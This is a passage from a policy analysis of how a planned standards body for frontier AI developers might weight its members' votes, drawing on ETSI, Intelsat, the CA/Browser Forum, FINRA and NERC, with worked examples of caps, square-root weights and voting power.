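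### Would large developers join without extra votes?

A voluntary standard won't protect anyone from a large developer that stays out of the standards body, however wisely the other members vote. The body might therefore have to offer the largest developers extra votes to get them to join, even if their judgement is no better than anyone else's.

Most of the evidence for giving larger developers more votes comes from organisations of governments. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) summarises research on their voting rules. It is a rough note based on about 20 hours of work, and much of its information came from conversations with language models, so its account of individual cases deserves some caution.

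According to the theories that Forethought reviews, weighted votes should make it easier to recruit powerful states, but they should also reduce compliance with decisions and increase the risk that those states exploit weaker members. Requiring unanimity should improve compliance and reduce exploitation, but it makes decisions slow. In one post-war dataset of international organisations, about 20 percent used weighted votes, 45 percent used majority votes and 35 percent required unanimity.

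The International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea mining, is the clearest case in favour of weighting votes. According to Forethought, the United States wanted weighted votes and refused to join when a 1994 agreement divided the Authority's council into groups of states that must each approve a decision. Royalties were probably an obstacle too, since the Authority was supposed to collect them from mining companies and share them among its members.

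The United States did join Intelsat, which ran an international satellite network from 1964. The United States could have built the network alone but wanted the goodwill of an international organisation. Votes depended on telephone traffic, and the United States kept a majority of them, but at first important decisions also needed support from other members with at least 12.5 percent of the votes. For some decisions, this fell to 8.5 percent if members couldn't agree within 60 days. A later agreement limited the United States to 40 percent of the votes, however much it used the system. It had therefore accepted less power than strictly proportional votes would have given it.

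Powerful states have sometimes accepted equal votes too. They joined the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the post-war trade treaty, because it was mainly a forum for negotiation and they could easily withdraw. In the UN General Assembly, they made sure most resolutions would not bind them. The largest trading powers also got their way in GATT without extra votes. When some members resisted new commitments, these powers left and founded the World Trade Organization, and the others had to follow to keep the benefits of trading with them under the treaty.

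The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI looks more like GATT than the Seabed Authority. Three of the leading developers are creating it, and nobody has announced a penalty for ignoring its standards. Large developers would risk little by accepting equal votes in a body they could leave. If a government made the standards binding, large developers would have more to fear from being outvoted, but the government could also make membership compulsory, so the body would no longer need to offer them extra votes to win their consent.

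Large developers have the strongest case for weighted votes when leaving is possible but costly, for example if insurers and major customers insist on certification. Suppose membership is worth $100 million a year to a large developer. Under equal votes, it expects to be outvoted three times a year on standards that would each cost it $50 million, so it stays out. If a different voting rule reduced that to once a year, joining would be worth a net $50 million a year.

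The number of votes needed to persuade the developer to join depends on what it would gain and lose, which its share of compute doesn't determine. Governments have bargained over voting weights before. Forethought notes that European Union members negotiated theirs under the Treaty of Nice instead of deriving them from an objective measure.

Smaller developers would also have to agree, and compute-weighted votes would give the makers of capable open models little reason to join. Developing countries have often opposed weighted votes for similar reasons, although some supported them in development banks and commodity organisations. Forethought suggests that members may find weighted votes more acceptable where they contribute a lot of money. Developers that funded most of the Authority's work could argue for more votes on that basis, but a member's contribution might not be proportional to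 its compute.

A formal veto for the largest developers might also create legal problems in the United States. Allied Tube's lawyer conceded to the U.S. Supreme Court that the company could not have claimed immunity if the association had given steel manufacturers a veto over its code. A veto wouldn't be illegal just because it lacked immunity, but a court could examine whether the developers had used it to suppress competition.

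### Proportional weights or something flatter?

Only the identity argument calls for votes in direct proportion to size. Suppose a blockchain gave each account votes equal to the square root of its tokens. An account with 64 tokens would have eight votes, but its owner could divide the tokens equally among four accounts and get 16. Buterin therefore says that such rules require proof that each account belongs to a different person. AI developers couldn't split themselves up as easily without being noticed, so a standards body could use a rule under which votes rise more slowly than size.

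The knowledge and consent arguments both hold in a limited form. A developer with demonstrably better judgement could reasonably have a few votes where others have one, as long as its interests don't conflict too strongly with the public's. A developer whose participation is essential could have enough votes to avoid being constantly outvoted. The stake argument adds little, because most of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on outsiders whether its developer was large or small.

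By 2019, Larimer himself no longer trusted any one measure of influence. CryptoGlobe (2019) quotes him as saying that any single metric, including stake and computing power, would become "dominated by an entrenched few who are most adept." He recommended combining many measures.

Proportional and flatter weights would start out fairly similar for the five developers in Epoch AI's estimates, because the largest had less than three times the compute of the smallest. The difference would widen as some developers grew faster than others. The knowledge argument would justify the majority Anthropic reaches at the end of 2030 in the earlier growth example only if Anthropic's judgement about safety improved dramatically relative to its rivals' before then.

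## What happens in industry bodies where size already counts?

ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, already uses a scale on which members' votes rise more slowly than their size. ETSI and two other bodies are closer precedents for AI developers than blockchains are, because their members are known organisations that have to work under the rules. Intelsat, a satellite consortium, gave countries votes in line with their use of the network and later capped the largest member's votes. The CA/Browser Forum, which sets rules for website security, gives each company one vote, but Apple has enforced a limit that the Forum had voted down. All three bodies limit their largest members' votes in some way, but in two of them a large member got its way outside the vote.

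### ETSI's turnover classes

ETSI writes standards for telephone networks, broadcasting and related technology. Companies join it directly, alongside universities, associations and government departments. Under the rules ETSI (2026) published on 1 September, the number of votes a company gets depends on its yearly worldwide turnover from electronic communications.

| Turnover from electronic communications (€ million) | Votes |
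|---|---|
| Small and medium-sized firms, as EU law defines them | 3 |
| Other companies, up to 135 | 4 |
| 136–200 | 5 |
| 201–450 | 6 |
| 451–700 | 8 |
| 701–1,350 | 10 |
| 1,351–2,000 | 13 |
| 2,001–3,500 | 16 |
| 3,501–5,000 | 20 |
| 5,001–8,000 | 24 |
| Above 8,000 | 29 |

A company with a turnover of €8.1 billion has only about seven times as many votes as one with €135 million, although its turnover is 60 times as large. Votes therefore rise slightly more slowly with turnover than they would under a square-root rule. Turnover above €8 billion brings no additional votes.

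OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest independent AI developers, would have fairly similar weights on this scale. In 2025 OpenAI had 74 percent of their combined revenue, but ETSI's classes would have given it 59 percent of their combined votes, or 29 to Anthropic's 20. By late 2026 both companies had revenue far above €8 billion a year, so they would have 29 votes each, and nobody would need to settle whose revenue figure was right.

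Below the top class, a company's exact turnover still matters, because crossing the €8 billion line gains it five votes. Members declare their own turnover at least once a year, and the General Assembly, ETSI's highest body, decides if a member and the Director-General can't agree on the member's class. Sales between companies in the same group don't count, but sales to other members do, so two members could still inflate each other's turnover. The membership fee discourages this, because it also depends on the class, so a company that overstates its turnover pays more.

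ETSI also allows only one weighted vote per corporate group. If two companies with 29 votes each merge, their combined votes fall from 58 to 29, whereas under compute-weighted voting they would keep all 58. But the flat scale is vulnerable to bloc voting, which the steel companies used in *Allied Tube*. Ten small allied firms have 30 votes between them, one more than the largest company in the industry.

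### Consensus first, then 71 percent

ETSI's members must first look for consensus, which means that no important group keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue. If they can't reach it, a proposal needs 71 percent of the votes cast to pass, and abstentions don't count.

It is unclear how often a vote settles a real dispute. Some documents, called ETSI Standards and ETSI Guides, always go to a weighted vote of the members even if everyone agrees, so the number of votes would overstate the number of disagreements. Ballots are also secret by default. Secrecy is easier to maintain at ETSI than it would be among a dozen AI developers, because hundreds of members share about ten different weights and many combinations of voters produce the same total.

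Suppose a body of 12 AI developers adopted the scale and the quota. Four have revenue of €40 billion each, three have €1 billion and five have €100 million.

| Voting rule | Share of votes held by the four largest (%) | Can the four pass a standard alone at 71 percent? | Can the other eight block one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to revenue | 98 | Yes | No |
| ETSI's scale | 70 | No | Yes |
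| One vote each | 33 | No | Yes |

Under ETSI's scale, the four largest developers have 116 of the 166 votes and need 118 to pass a standard, so the support of one small developer would be enough. Any two of the four can block a standard, while the eight others can block one only if they all oppose it. The scale therefore gives small developers some bargaining power, but much less than equal votes would.

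In ETSI, one large company's 29 votes are a small fraction of the total, so large companies have to act together to win. But a large multinational has as many votes as the German government department that belongs to ETSI, and nearly ten times as many as a university or a non-profit association of users. An American company can become a full member through a European subsidiary, and its votes then depend on the whole group's worldwide turnover, however little it earns in Europe.

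Small members don't have to attend ETSI's General Assembly, which can meet with members holding only 40 percent of the full members' weight, present or by proxy. If exactly that much takes part and nobody abstains, 28.4 percent of the full members' weight can pass a proposal. No member may cast more than three proxies in one decision, which limits the power of anyone who collects absent members' votes. EOSIO had no comparable limit when nearly 70 percent of its voting weight went through proxies.

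Large companies also can't use their votes to increase their weights. Only national delegations vote on the rules of procedure and the statutes, with quotas of 71 and 75 percent. Each delegation has to consider the views of all the ETSI members in its country, so companies can still lobby for a change, but they need to persuade a coalition of countries.

### Why the EU took some decisions away from companies

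The European Union cares who votes at ETSI because some ETSI standards support EU law. Volpato and Eliantonio (2024) write that the EU commonly uses standards to complement legislation. A company that influences such a standard can therefore influence what the law requires in practice.

In its standardisation strategy of February 2022, the European Commission complained that decision-making at ETSI gave certain corporate interests too much voting power. It said some multinationals had more votes than bodies representing whole groups of stakeholders. It also worried about undue influence from outside Europe.

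Regulation 2022/2480, which the EU adopted that December, addressed both complaints. It covers standards that the Commission requests to support EU law and policy. Only national standards bodies now decide whether to accept a request, which new projects should carry it out, and whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standards.

ETSI did this by creating a separate group of national bodies, which has 25 days to vote on a request. Germany, France and Italy have 29 votes each and Malta has three, so the reform replaced weights based on turnover with weights negotiated between countries. A national body loses its vote if nobody from its country pays the contribution that ETSI sets according to national income.

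ETSI has long defended companies' direct participation as a strength, since the firms that build networks know what will work. Its changes preserve most of that model. Companies still do much of the drafting, including for standards the Commission requested, and they still vote by size on ETSI Standards and Guides. Organisations for consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses can comment on drafts for the Commission but can't vote on them.

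National votes only partly limit corporate influence, because companies without a vote can still contribute staff and prepared drafts. When the Commission requested standards for the AI Act in 2023, it asked CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national bodies, rather than ETSI. Yet Corporate Europe Observatory later found that companies and consultancies supplied more than half of the people it could identify on the drafting committee.

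### Intelsat's shrinking majority

Intelsat's founders faced a harder problem than ETSI's, because one member was bigger than all the others combined. In 1964 the United States, which led in communications satellites, agreed with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia to build a worldwide network. Each country's votes equalled its quota, the share of the costs it had to pay. The founders based the quotas on expected use, which they estimated from international telephone traffic.

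The measure favoured the United States. It also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, so calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico added to the American vote. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) puts the American share at 60.1 percent at the start and says it could never fall below 50.5 percent. These two figures don't quite agree. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) limited later members to 17 percent in total and reduced everyone else's quota in proportion. The American share could therefore fall no lower than 83 percent of its original size, and a floor of 50.5 percent implies a starting share of nearly 61 percent.

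The United States could win any ordinary vote alone. It needed 12.5 points from other members only for 14 kinds of decision, including budgets and the choice of satellite. The founders chose that number deliberately. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 percent, so the United States needed at least one European vote. For a few of these decisions, the requirement could later drop to 8.5 points, which the three non-European allies could supply, so Europe could delay those decisions but not block them permanently. According to Forethought, Britain had also insisted that European countries be free to vote separately, which gave the United States a better chance of finding a partner.

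Smaller members had little direct say. A country with a quota below 1.5 percent had to share a seat on the governing committee. Comsat, the company that represented the United States, also managed the network from day to day. A developer could have similar influence over a standards body if most of the body's staff came from that developer.

#### The 1971 agreement

The founders had promised in 1964 to negotiate a permanent agreement, and they did. Countries finished the text in 1971, and it took effect in 1973. JAXA's *Article IX*, a copy of the voting rules kept by Japan's space agency, shows four changes that protected other members:

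- If a governor's share exceeded the 40 percent cap, the other governors divided the excess equally, which helped the smallest most.
- A substantive decision needed two-thirds of the votes and the support of at least four governors.
- A decision could also pass without two-thirds of the votes if all but three governors supported it.
- Five or more small members from one region could share a seat, however little they had invested, up to a limit of two such seats per region and five in total.

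On a board of 20 governors, a member with half of the use would lose ten percentage points to the cap. Each of the other 19 would gain about half a point, so a governor with 1 percent would end up with just over 1.5 percent. A member at the cap could still prevent the others from reaching two-thirds. But if it had only two allies, the remaining 17 governors could outvote it under the third rule, so it would need three allies for a secure veto.

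Votes at Intelsat followed use, so the cap stopped mattering as other countries' use of the network grew faster than America's. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 1996 that Comsat held 19 percent of Intelsat, still the largest single share. The opposite happened on EOSIO, where producers could use their pay to add to their stake.

The same rule would have concentrated power if the largest member had been growing fastest. In 1964 both sides expected the American lead in technology to shrink, and the United States accepted less influence later in return for a quick start and control over the first decisions. An AI developer that expects its compute or revenue to grow faster than its rivals' has much less reason to promise a renegotiation. The other members would need to secure that promise before the growth happened.

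#### The United States uses its market instead

By the late 1990s the United States wanted Intelsat to become a private company, because commercial satellite operators were competing with an organisation with treaty privileges, but the country no longer had enough votes to force the change. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Open-Market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act* (1999) described Intelsat as an organisation the United States could "influence, but not control".

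The committee therefore proposed to use the American market as leverage. Intelsat would have no direct access to American customers until it privatised, and if it failed to do so properly by January 2002, the President would have to withdraw the United States from Intelsat. Congress passed a version of the bill in 2000, and Intelsat became a private company in July 2001, according to GAO.

The threat may not have been decisive. In its estimate for the Senate Commerce Committee, the budget office had already noted that most observers expected privatisation by 2002. Forethought attributes privatisation mainly to competition from other satellites and undersea cables, which had weakened rich countries' support for Intelsat. Comsat would also have lost money by leaving, since Intelsat would have repaid its investment at less than market value. Even so, a member with 19 percent of the votes could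 put more pressure on the organisation than any other member could.

#### Is Intelsat a good model for AI?

Forethought offers Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. It argues that weighted votes, with larger majorities for important decisions, could let the United States keep primary control while giving its allies real influence. It doesn't claim that such a project would be desirable, or settle how the votes should be weighted.

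The speed of the original deal is the best evidence for this proposal. The countries reached their first agreement two years after the American law that authorised negotiations, and the network covered the world by 1969. Most early decisions were unanimous, but that doesn't prove every country liked them, since the others knew the dominant member would win a vote.

Forethought also acknowledges important differences, including AGI's greater military value and its development by private companies. A standards body would also differ from Intelsat because AI developers can sell their models without help from its other members. Intelsat's members jointly owned satellites and needed each other to make the network useful, since a call has to reach a ground station in another country. An organisation that mainly restrains its members has less to offer a large company that is reluctant to join than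 one that builds something for its members to share.

### Apple and the CA/Browser Forum

A website's security certificate helps a browser confirm it has reached the right site and set up an encrypted connection. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and browser makers decide which authorities and certificates their software will accept. The two groups meet in the CA/Browser Forum to agree on common requirements.

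Each member has one vote, regardless of size, but certificate issuers and browser makers must approve a proposal separately, issuers by two-thirds of the votes they cast and browser makers by more than half. Neither group can therefore impose a rule on the other through a vote, however many members it has.

In 2019 Google proposed cutting the maximum lifetime of a certificate from 825 days to 398. If someone steals a certificate's secret key, or a domain changes hands, the certificate can remain dangerous until it expires. Many issuers objected that their customers replaced certificates by hand and would have to do it twice as often. Browser makers voted 7–0 in favour, but issuers voted 20–11 against, so the ballot failed.

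Apple imposed the limit anyway, announcing in February 2020 that its software would reject certificates issued from 1 September that lasted longer than 398 days. Issuers could still sell two-year certificates, but websites using them would not work properly on iPhones. Google and Mozilla adopted the same limit, and the Forum added it to its requirements that summer. The issuers' two-to-one vote against the limit had delayed it by only about half a year.

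Weighting the issuers' votes by size could have changed the 2019 result, depending on the measure. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives certificates away, was one of the largest issuers by number of certificates and voted yes. It already limited its certificates to 90 days, so it would not have had to change anything under the proposal. It would have had a great deal of voting power if votes were weighted by certificates issued, but almost none if they were weighted by sales.

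#### The 2025 ballot

By the time Apple proposed much shorter lifetimes, the issuers' resistance had largely disappeared. In April 2025 the issuers approved Apple's plan by 25 votes to none, with five abstentions, and all four browser makers that voted supported it. The maximum lifetime fell to 200 days in March 2026, and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029.

Issuers had other reasons to agree besides fear of another defeat. Software for replacing certificates automatically had become more common, and some issuers sell it. Issuers also won a delay of about two years in the final stage, compared with an earlier draft. But Google had already announced in 2023 that it intended to move to a 90-day limit, and issuers remembered 2020. The 25–0 vote therefore doesn't show how many of them would have chosen shorter lifetimes if browser makers had been unable to impose them.

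A browser maker can also stop trusting an issuer. In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would reject new certificates from Entrust, a long-established issuer, because it had repeatedly failed to follow the rules. In January 2025 Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo, a rival. A majority vote of the Forum's members could not have removed Chrome's trust in Entrust or stopped Google from removing it.

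#### Why strictness won

Apple's power worked in favour of security because site owners want to reach the users of every major browser, so their certificates have to meet the strictest browser's rules. If Apple had wanted longer certificate lifetimes than Google, its preference would have made no difference, because sites would still have needed certificates that Chrome accepted.

AI developers are in a different position because they don't need their rivals' permission to release a model. A developer that wants weaker testing can do less of it. Even the most cautious developer can make only its own models safer, and an accident can still come from a less cautious one. The large members of an AI standards body could therefore defy a vote as Apple did, but they could more easily avoid a strict rule this way than impose one.

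Issuers and website owners had to do most of the extra work for shorter certificates, while Apple's customers got part of the benefit. An AI developer that supports a demanding test, by contrast, has to pay for its own testing.

Cloud companies are the nearest equivalent to browser makers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell other developers' models to business customers, and each could refuse to carry a model that had not passed an outside audit. A developer that wanted to sell through all three would have to meet the strictest company's rule. This would work less well than Apple's limit, because a large developer can also sell directly to customers. All three cloud companies also develop their own models and own shares in other developers, so a refusal that looked like caution might be an attempt to hold back a competitor.

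### How the three compare with the blockchain record

| | ETSI | Intelsat | CA/Browser Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest member's formal power | 29 votes, against 3 for a small firm | About 61% at first, later no more than 40% | One vote |
| Protection for small members | Flat scale, 71% quota | Extra votes from the cap, shared seats, minimum number of supporters | Equal votes within each group |
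| How the balance of power changed | EU law | Promised renegotiation, then growth elsewhere | Browser makers' own policies |

Formal voting weight was a poor guide to who won. On EOSIO, producers stopped payments to Block.one despite its large holding, and at the CA/Browser Forum, Apple defeated 20 certificate issuers with one vote. Both won because they controlled something the other side needed. EOSIO's producers controlled the ledger, and Apple controlled access to its users. Steem's exchanges had a similar advantage because they held their customers' coins, but they had to turn those coins into votes to use it.

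Small members seem to participate more than small token holders do, at least when a decision affects what they sell. Thirty-one issuers, including small national ones, voted for or against the 2019 ballot. This supports the expectation that nearly every AI developer would vote on an important standard. High turnout guarantees little, though, because the small issuers voted and won but still had to comply.

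The three cases differ most from blockchains in what the losing side could do. Steem's users copied the ledger and left Sun behind. A certificate issuer that left the Forum would still have needed Apple's software to accept its certificates. Some Intelsat members built their own regional satellite systems, but only the United States could demand a complete reorganisation by threatening to leave. This matches the earlier argument that the right to leave a voluntary body is worth most to its largest members.

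These bodies also differ in how their voting rules can be changed. Large token holders on a blockchain can usually vote on the rules that give them power, either directly or through the committee they elect. At ETSI, countries rather than companies control the voting rules, and the EU can change the law that ETSI operates under. Intelsat's smaller members secured a date for renegotiation before the United States had the network it wanted. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI has no government above it so far, and its three founders would set both the voting weights and the rules for changing them.

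## Which rules would limit the largest developers?

The founders could borrow from several designs published in 2026. None of the four main designs would give larger developers more votes. They would limit the largest firms chiefly by putting people from outside the industry on the board, and two would give those people a majority. A body that does weight votes by size could combine a two-thirds quota with either a cap on each developer's votes or square-root weights, which often stops any one developer from blocking a standard. However, all of these rules can let a few reluctant members block a strict standard, and they give the largest developers a reason to stay out.

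### Four designs from 2026

The earliest design came from a Harvard law student in April, in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026). He wanted Congress to create a self-regulatory organization (SRO) for AI, overseen by a government agency. Companies above certain levels of compute, revenue or research spending would have to join. He expected perhaps a dozen members, each with a board seat. The board would also include independent directors approved by the agency.

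In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a similar "frontier AI regulatory organization". Its board would mix independent directors and industry representatives, but Google didn't specify how many of each. In July, Hassabis published his own plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wanted the board to include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, but he gave no number of seats and no voting rule. He also wanted independent members to have a majority, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

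By the end of July, Thomas had changed his mind about the seats. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes that members elect a smaller group of industry governors, with two or three more independents than industry governors on the board. He thinks elections would make it harder for one firm to push through rules that hurt its rivals more than itself. A seat for every firm would also make the board unwieldy, since 12 members and 14 independents would add up to 26 people. He accepts that each founding firm may need a guaranteed seat until membership passes a set number.

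| Design | Industry seats | Independent seats | Who defines a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, April | One per member | Number not given | Congress |
| Google, June | Number not given | Number not given | A federal standards agency or the body itself |
| Hassabis, July | Number not given | A majority | The body itself |
| Thomas, July | Elected by members | Two or three more than industry | The supervising agency |

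These designs use compute and revenue only to decide who joins. Google's design and Thomas's July design would both start with models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and later replace this threshold with a test of what a model can do. Hassabis would use tests of ability from the start.

Whoever defines a frontier model decides which companies pay for testing and which ones vote on it, so Thomas argues that existing members shouldn't write the definition. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would let them write it. Its founders could set the threshold high enough to keep a rival out while they wrote the standards, then lower it and apply the finished standards to that rival.

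Thomas would also exclude some companies on purpose. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules in the American market but would have no votes or board seats. He points out that their staff couldn't get the security clearances needed for sensitive tests, and that foreign companies already list their shares in New York under rules they didn't help to write. Excluding them may be reasonable for a national regulator, but it would leave Canada's Cohere in the position that Aidan Gomez complained about. Companies that deploy open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would answer to the supervising agency and have no part in the SRO. Hassabis, by contrast, would give open-source developers a voice on the board.

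### How large should an independent majority be?

Suppose a board has five industry governors and seven independents, and decides by simple majority, which is seven votes. If all five industry governors agree, they still need two independents. The independents can outvote a united industry only if all seven agree.

An eighth independent would let that side lose one of its own members and still win. But industry would still need only two converts, because seven votes would be enough on a board of 13 as well. In general, if independents outnumber industry by *d*, a united industry needs

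⌊*d*/2⌋ + 1

of them, where the brackets mean rounding down. To make industry win over four independents instead of two, the board would need a lead of six.

A single large developer would have much less power than a united industry, because its one governor would need six allies. Rivals often have different interests in a standard, since the same test may cost one developer far more than another. The board's independence would therefore matter most when a standard is expensive for every developer, as in the earlier example of a test that cost developers more than it saved them.

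Elections for the industry seats need their own safeguards. Thomas doesn't specify a ballot rule. If 12 developers elected five members and each could vote for five candidates, seven allied firms could win all five seats. Cumulative voting would guarantee the other five firms two seats if they coordinated.

### FINRA's public and industry governors

Most of these designs draw on FINRA, the brokers' regulator, but public governors hold only half of the 22 votes on its board. FINRA's current board page lists 11 public governors, 10 industry governors and the chief executive. Thomas and a FINRA appointment notice both give 12 public governors and 10 from industry. The by-law in FINRA's *Composition and Qualifications of the Board* requires only that public governors outnumber industry governors.

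Member firms elect seven of the 22 governors, and each firm votes only within its own size band. A firm's band depends on how many registered persons (licensed staff such as brokers) it employs.

| Band | Registered persons | Firms in April 2026 | Elected seats | Firms per seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1–150 | 2,847 | 3 | 949 |
| Mid-size | 151–499 | Not given | 1 | Not given |
| Large | 500 or more | 156 | 3 | 52 |

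The numbers of firms come from FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026), and the last column is calculated by division. A large firm's vote carries about 18 times as much weight as a small firm's, a much smaller gap than proportional voting would produce. A bank with 10,000 registered persons is 1,000 times the size of a broker with ten, but it has no more votes than a firm with 500. Small firms also have seats that large firms can't win by outvoting them, however fast they grow.

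A nominating committee of the board usually chooses the candidates, but firms can add others by petition. A large-firm candidate needs signatures from five firms, and a small-firm candidate needs them from 86. In 2026 the committee nominated nobody for the small-firm seat and left it to petitions.

A dozen AI developers could use bands too. If the four largest elected two governors and the other eight elected two more, each large developer's vote would count twice as much as a small one's. A firm would gain less by crossing the boundary between bands than by increasing a proportional weight, since crossing would only move it into an election with four or five voters. But the bands would probably need frequent revision because AI companies grow quickly.

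Elections fill less than a third of FINRA's board. The board appoints the public governors and the other three industry governors from the committee's nominees. The current chair, Scott Curtis, is also chief operating officer of Raymond James Financial, a large brokerage. The by-laws give the chair little formal power beyond presiding over meetings.

### When independent members have industry ties

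In 2017, the Public Investors Arbitration Bar Association argued in its *FINRA Governance Review* that the industry had substantial control over FINRA even though the board had 13 public governors and 10 from industry. Waddell (2017), in *FINRA Board Rife With Conflicts*, reported that six of the 13 current and most recent public governors appeared to have conflicts of interest. The six included an executive of the world's largest hedge fund and a former industry governor whom FINRA had reclassified as public.

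PIABA's members are lawyers who represent investors in cases against brokers, so they have an interest in portraying FINRA as too close to the industry. The governors' outside posts also don't show how they voted. Still, FINRA's rules make it easy for people who have left the industry to become public governors. Under FINRA's *Article I Definitions*, a past job at a brokerage makes someone an industry governor only if they held it within the previous year. Today's public governors include a former chief financial officer of Piper Sandler and a retired chief information officer of Morgan Stanley. If both voted with all the industry governors, they would together have 12 of the 22 votes, a majority.

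Former brokerage staff may not favor the industry, and they may be better at noticing how a brokerage evades the rules. Conflicts of interest would be a bigger problem for an AI body, because there are fewer experts and many of them own shares in the companies they left. A former employee with $5 million of a developer's stock would have a direct interest in its next release, even after several years away. The body could require governors to sell such shares, or wait longer than a year before treating former staff as independent.

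The planned Authority's early list of names shows how closely connected the field is. 李 reports that the people being considered as scientific advisers include Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI, the government's testing centre. An adviser without a vote doesn't need to be as independent as a governor, and the founders had not yet approached everyone on the list. But a test like FINRA's, which bars public governors from material business relationships with the industry, could disqualify many who know most about the risks.

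Thomas would choose governors for judgement and skill in overseeing companies, and leave technical drafting to the staff. He would also require each independent candidate to win a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independents. The supervising agency could veto the winner. These rules should produce governors whom developers respect, but they let three of the five industry governors reject anyone they expect to be strict. If they blocked replacements for two departing independents, the independents would lose a two-seat lead over industry. Letting governors stay until a successor takes over would remove most of the benefit of blocking replacements.

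Thomas also relies on the board because a US president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies. He would give governors staggered terms of more than four years and let only the board remove them. This would protect them from political pressure, but it would also make a board that has come to favour industry harder to correct.

### Voting by segment on the electricity grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which Google cites as a model, writes reliability standards for the power grid under the oversight of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). It weights votes by the kind of business a voter represents. Its long-standing ballot rules divide voters into ten segments, including transmission owners, generators, large customers, small customers and public authorities. NERC began reviewing its standards process in 2025, so the details may change.

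A segment with at least ten yes or no votes has a weight of 1, however many more members vote. A smaller one has a weight of 0.1 per vote. If segment *s* casts *y<sub>s</sub>* votes for a standard and *n<sub>s</sub>* against, its weight is

*w<sub>s</sub>* = min(1, (*y<sub>s</sub>* + *n<sub>s</sub>*) / 10),

and the standard's approval is

Σ *w<sub>s</sub>* × *y<sub>s</sub>* / (*y<sub>s</sub>* + *n<sub>s</sub>*), divided by Σ *w<sub>s</sub>*.

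The standard needs two-thirds approval, and three-quarters of the people who signed up for the ballot must respond.

Suppose only three segments vote. Eight of the 80 generators vote yes, as do all 20 transmission owners and all ten large customers. The segments contribute 0.1, 1 and 1, for a total of 2.1 out of 3, or 70 percent. The standard passes, although only 38 of the 110 voters supported it.

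Packing a segment that already has many voters therefore achieves little. If another 80 generators joined and voted no, approval would fall only from 70 to 68 percent, and the standard would still pass. The 230 people whom the steel companies recruited in *Allied Tube* would have had much less effect under this rule, provided they all had to register as producers. A segment with few voters is easier to exploit, because each new recruit to a segment of five adds 0.1 to the total weight.

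An AI body could have separate segments for frontier developers, cloud companies, business customers and outside researchers. If each segment had a weight of 1, the last three could pass a standard with 75 percent approval even if every frontier developer opposed it. NERC can accept such results because federal law requires grid companies to follow its standards. Developers would probably leave a voluntary AI body the first time this happened, unless a government or major customers insisted that they comply.

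Segments also don't remove the advantage of being large. At NERC, a company and its affiliates together get one vote in each segment where the company qualifies. Google would qualify as a developer and a cloud company, and perhaps as a customer too.

### Caps, square roots and double majorities

Segment voting requires members of different kinds, so a body made up only of developers would have to adjust the weights or the quota instead. The earlier example, in which developers A, B, C and D hold 35, 30, 25 and 10 percent of the weight, shows what these adjustments can do.

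Square-root weights shrink the gap between large and small members. The square roots of 35, 30, 25 and 10 are about 5.92, 5.48, 5.00 and 3.16, which add up to 19.56. D's share of the votes rises from 10 percent to 3.16/19.56, or about 16 percent. Under a 30 percent cap, if the other members divide the excess equally as Intelsat's did, A and B each get 30 percent, C gets 27.5 and D gets 12.5.

The double majority here keeps the original weights, but a standard needs the support of three of the four members as well as more than half of the weight. The table measures power by the Banzhaf index, which counts how often a member's vote decides the result.

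| Rule | Votes of A / D (%) | Power of A / B / C / D (%) | Can A block alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional weights, simple majority | 35 / 10 | 33 / 33 / 33 / 0 | No |
| Proportional weights, two-thirds | 35 / 10 | 40 / 20 / 20 / 20 | Yes |
| Square-root weights, simple majority | 30 / 16 | 33 / 33 / 33 / 0 | No |
| Square-root weights, two-thirds | 30 / 16 | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | No |
| 30 percent cap, simple majority | 30 / 12.5 | 33 / 33 / 33 / 0 | No |
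| 30 percent cap, two-thirds | 30 / 12.5 | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | No |
| Double majority | 35 / 10 | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | No |

D's extra votes are still too few to affect the outcome under a simple majority. Raising the quota to two-thirds gives D power under every set of weights. At that quota, the square root and the cap help by removing A's veto.

In this example, under all three rules that give everyone equal power, any three members can pass a standard and any two can block one. The weight condition in the double majority never makes a difference, because even the three smallest members have 65 percent of the weight. The body could get the same results without auditing anyone's compute by giving each member one vote and requiring three out of four.

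The rules differ more if one member dominates. Suppose A has 55 percent of the weight, B 20, C 15 and D 10. With proportional votes and a simple majority, A decides every vote. Under the double majority, A needs two partners but keeps a veto, because the others have only 45 percent of the weight. Square-root weights cut A's share to 39 percent, which is still enough for a veto under a two-thirds quota. The 30 percent cap removes the veto, because the other three then have 70 percent of the votes.

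A cap on voting share removes a large member's veto only if the other members can reach the quota without that member. The cap can therefore be no higher than one-third under a two-thirds quota, and no higher than 29 percent under ETSI's 71 percent quota. Intelsat's 40 percent cap was too high to remove a veto.

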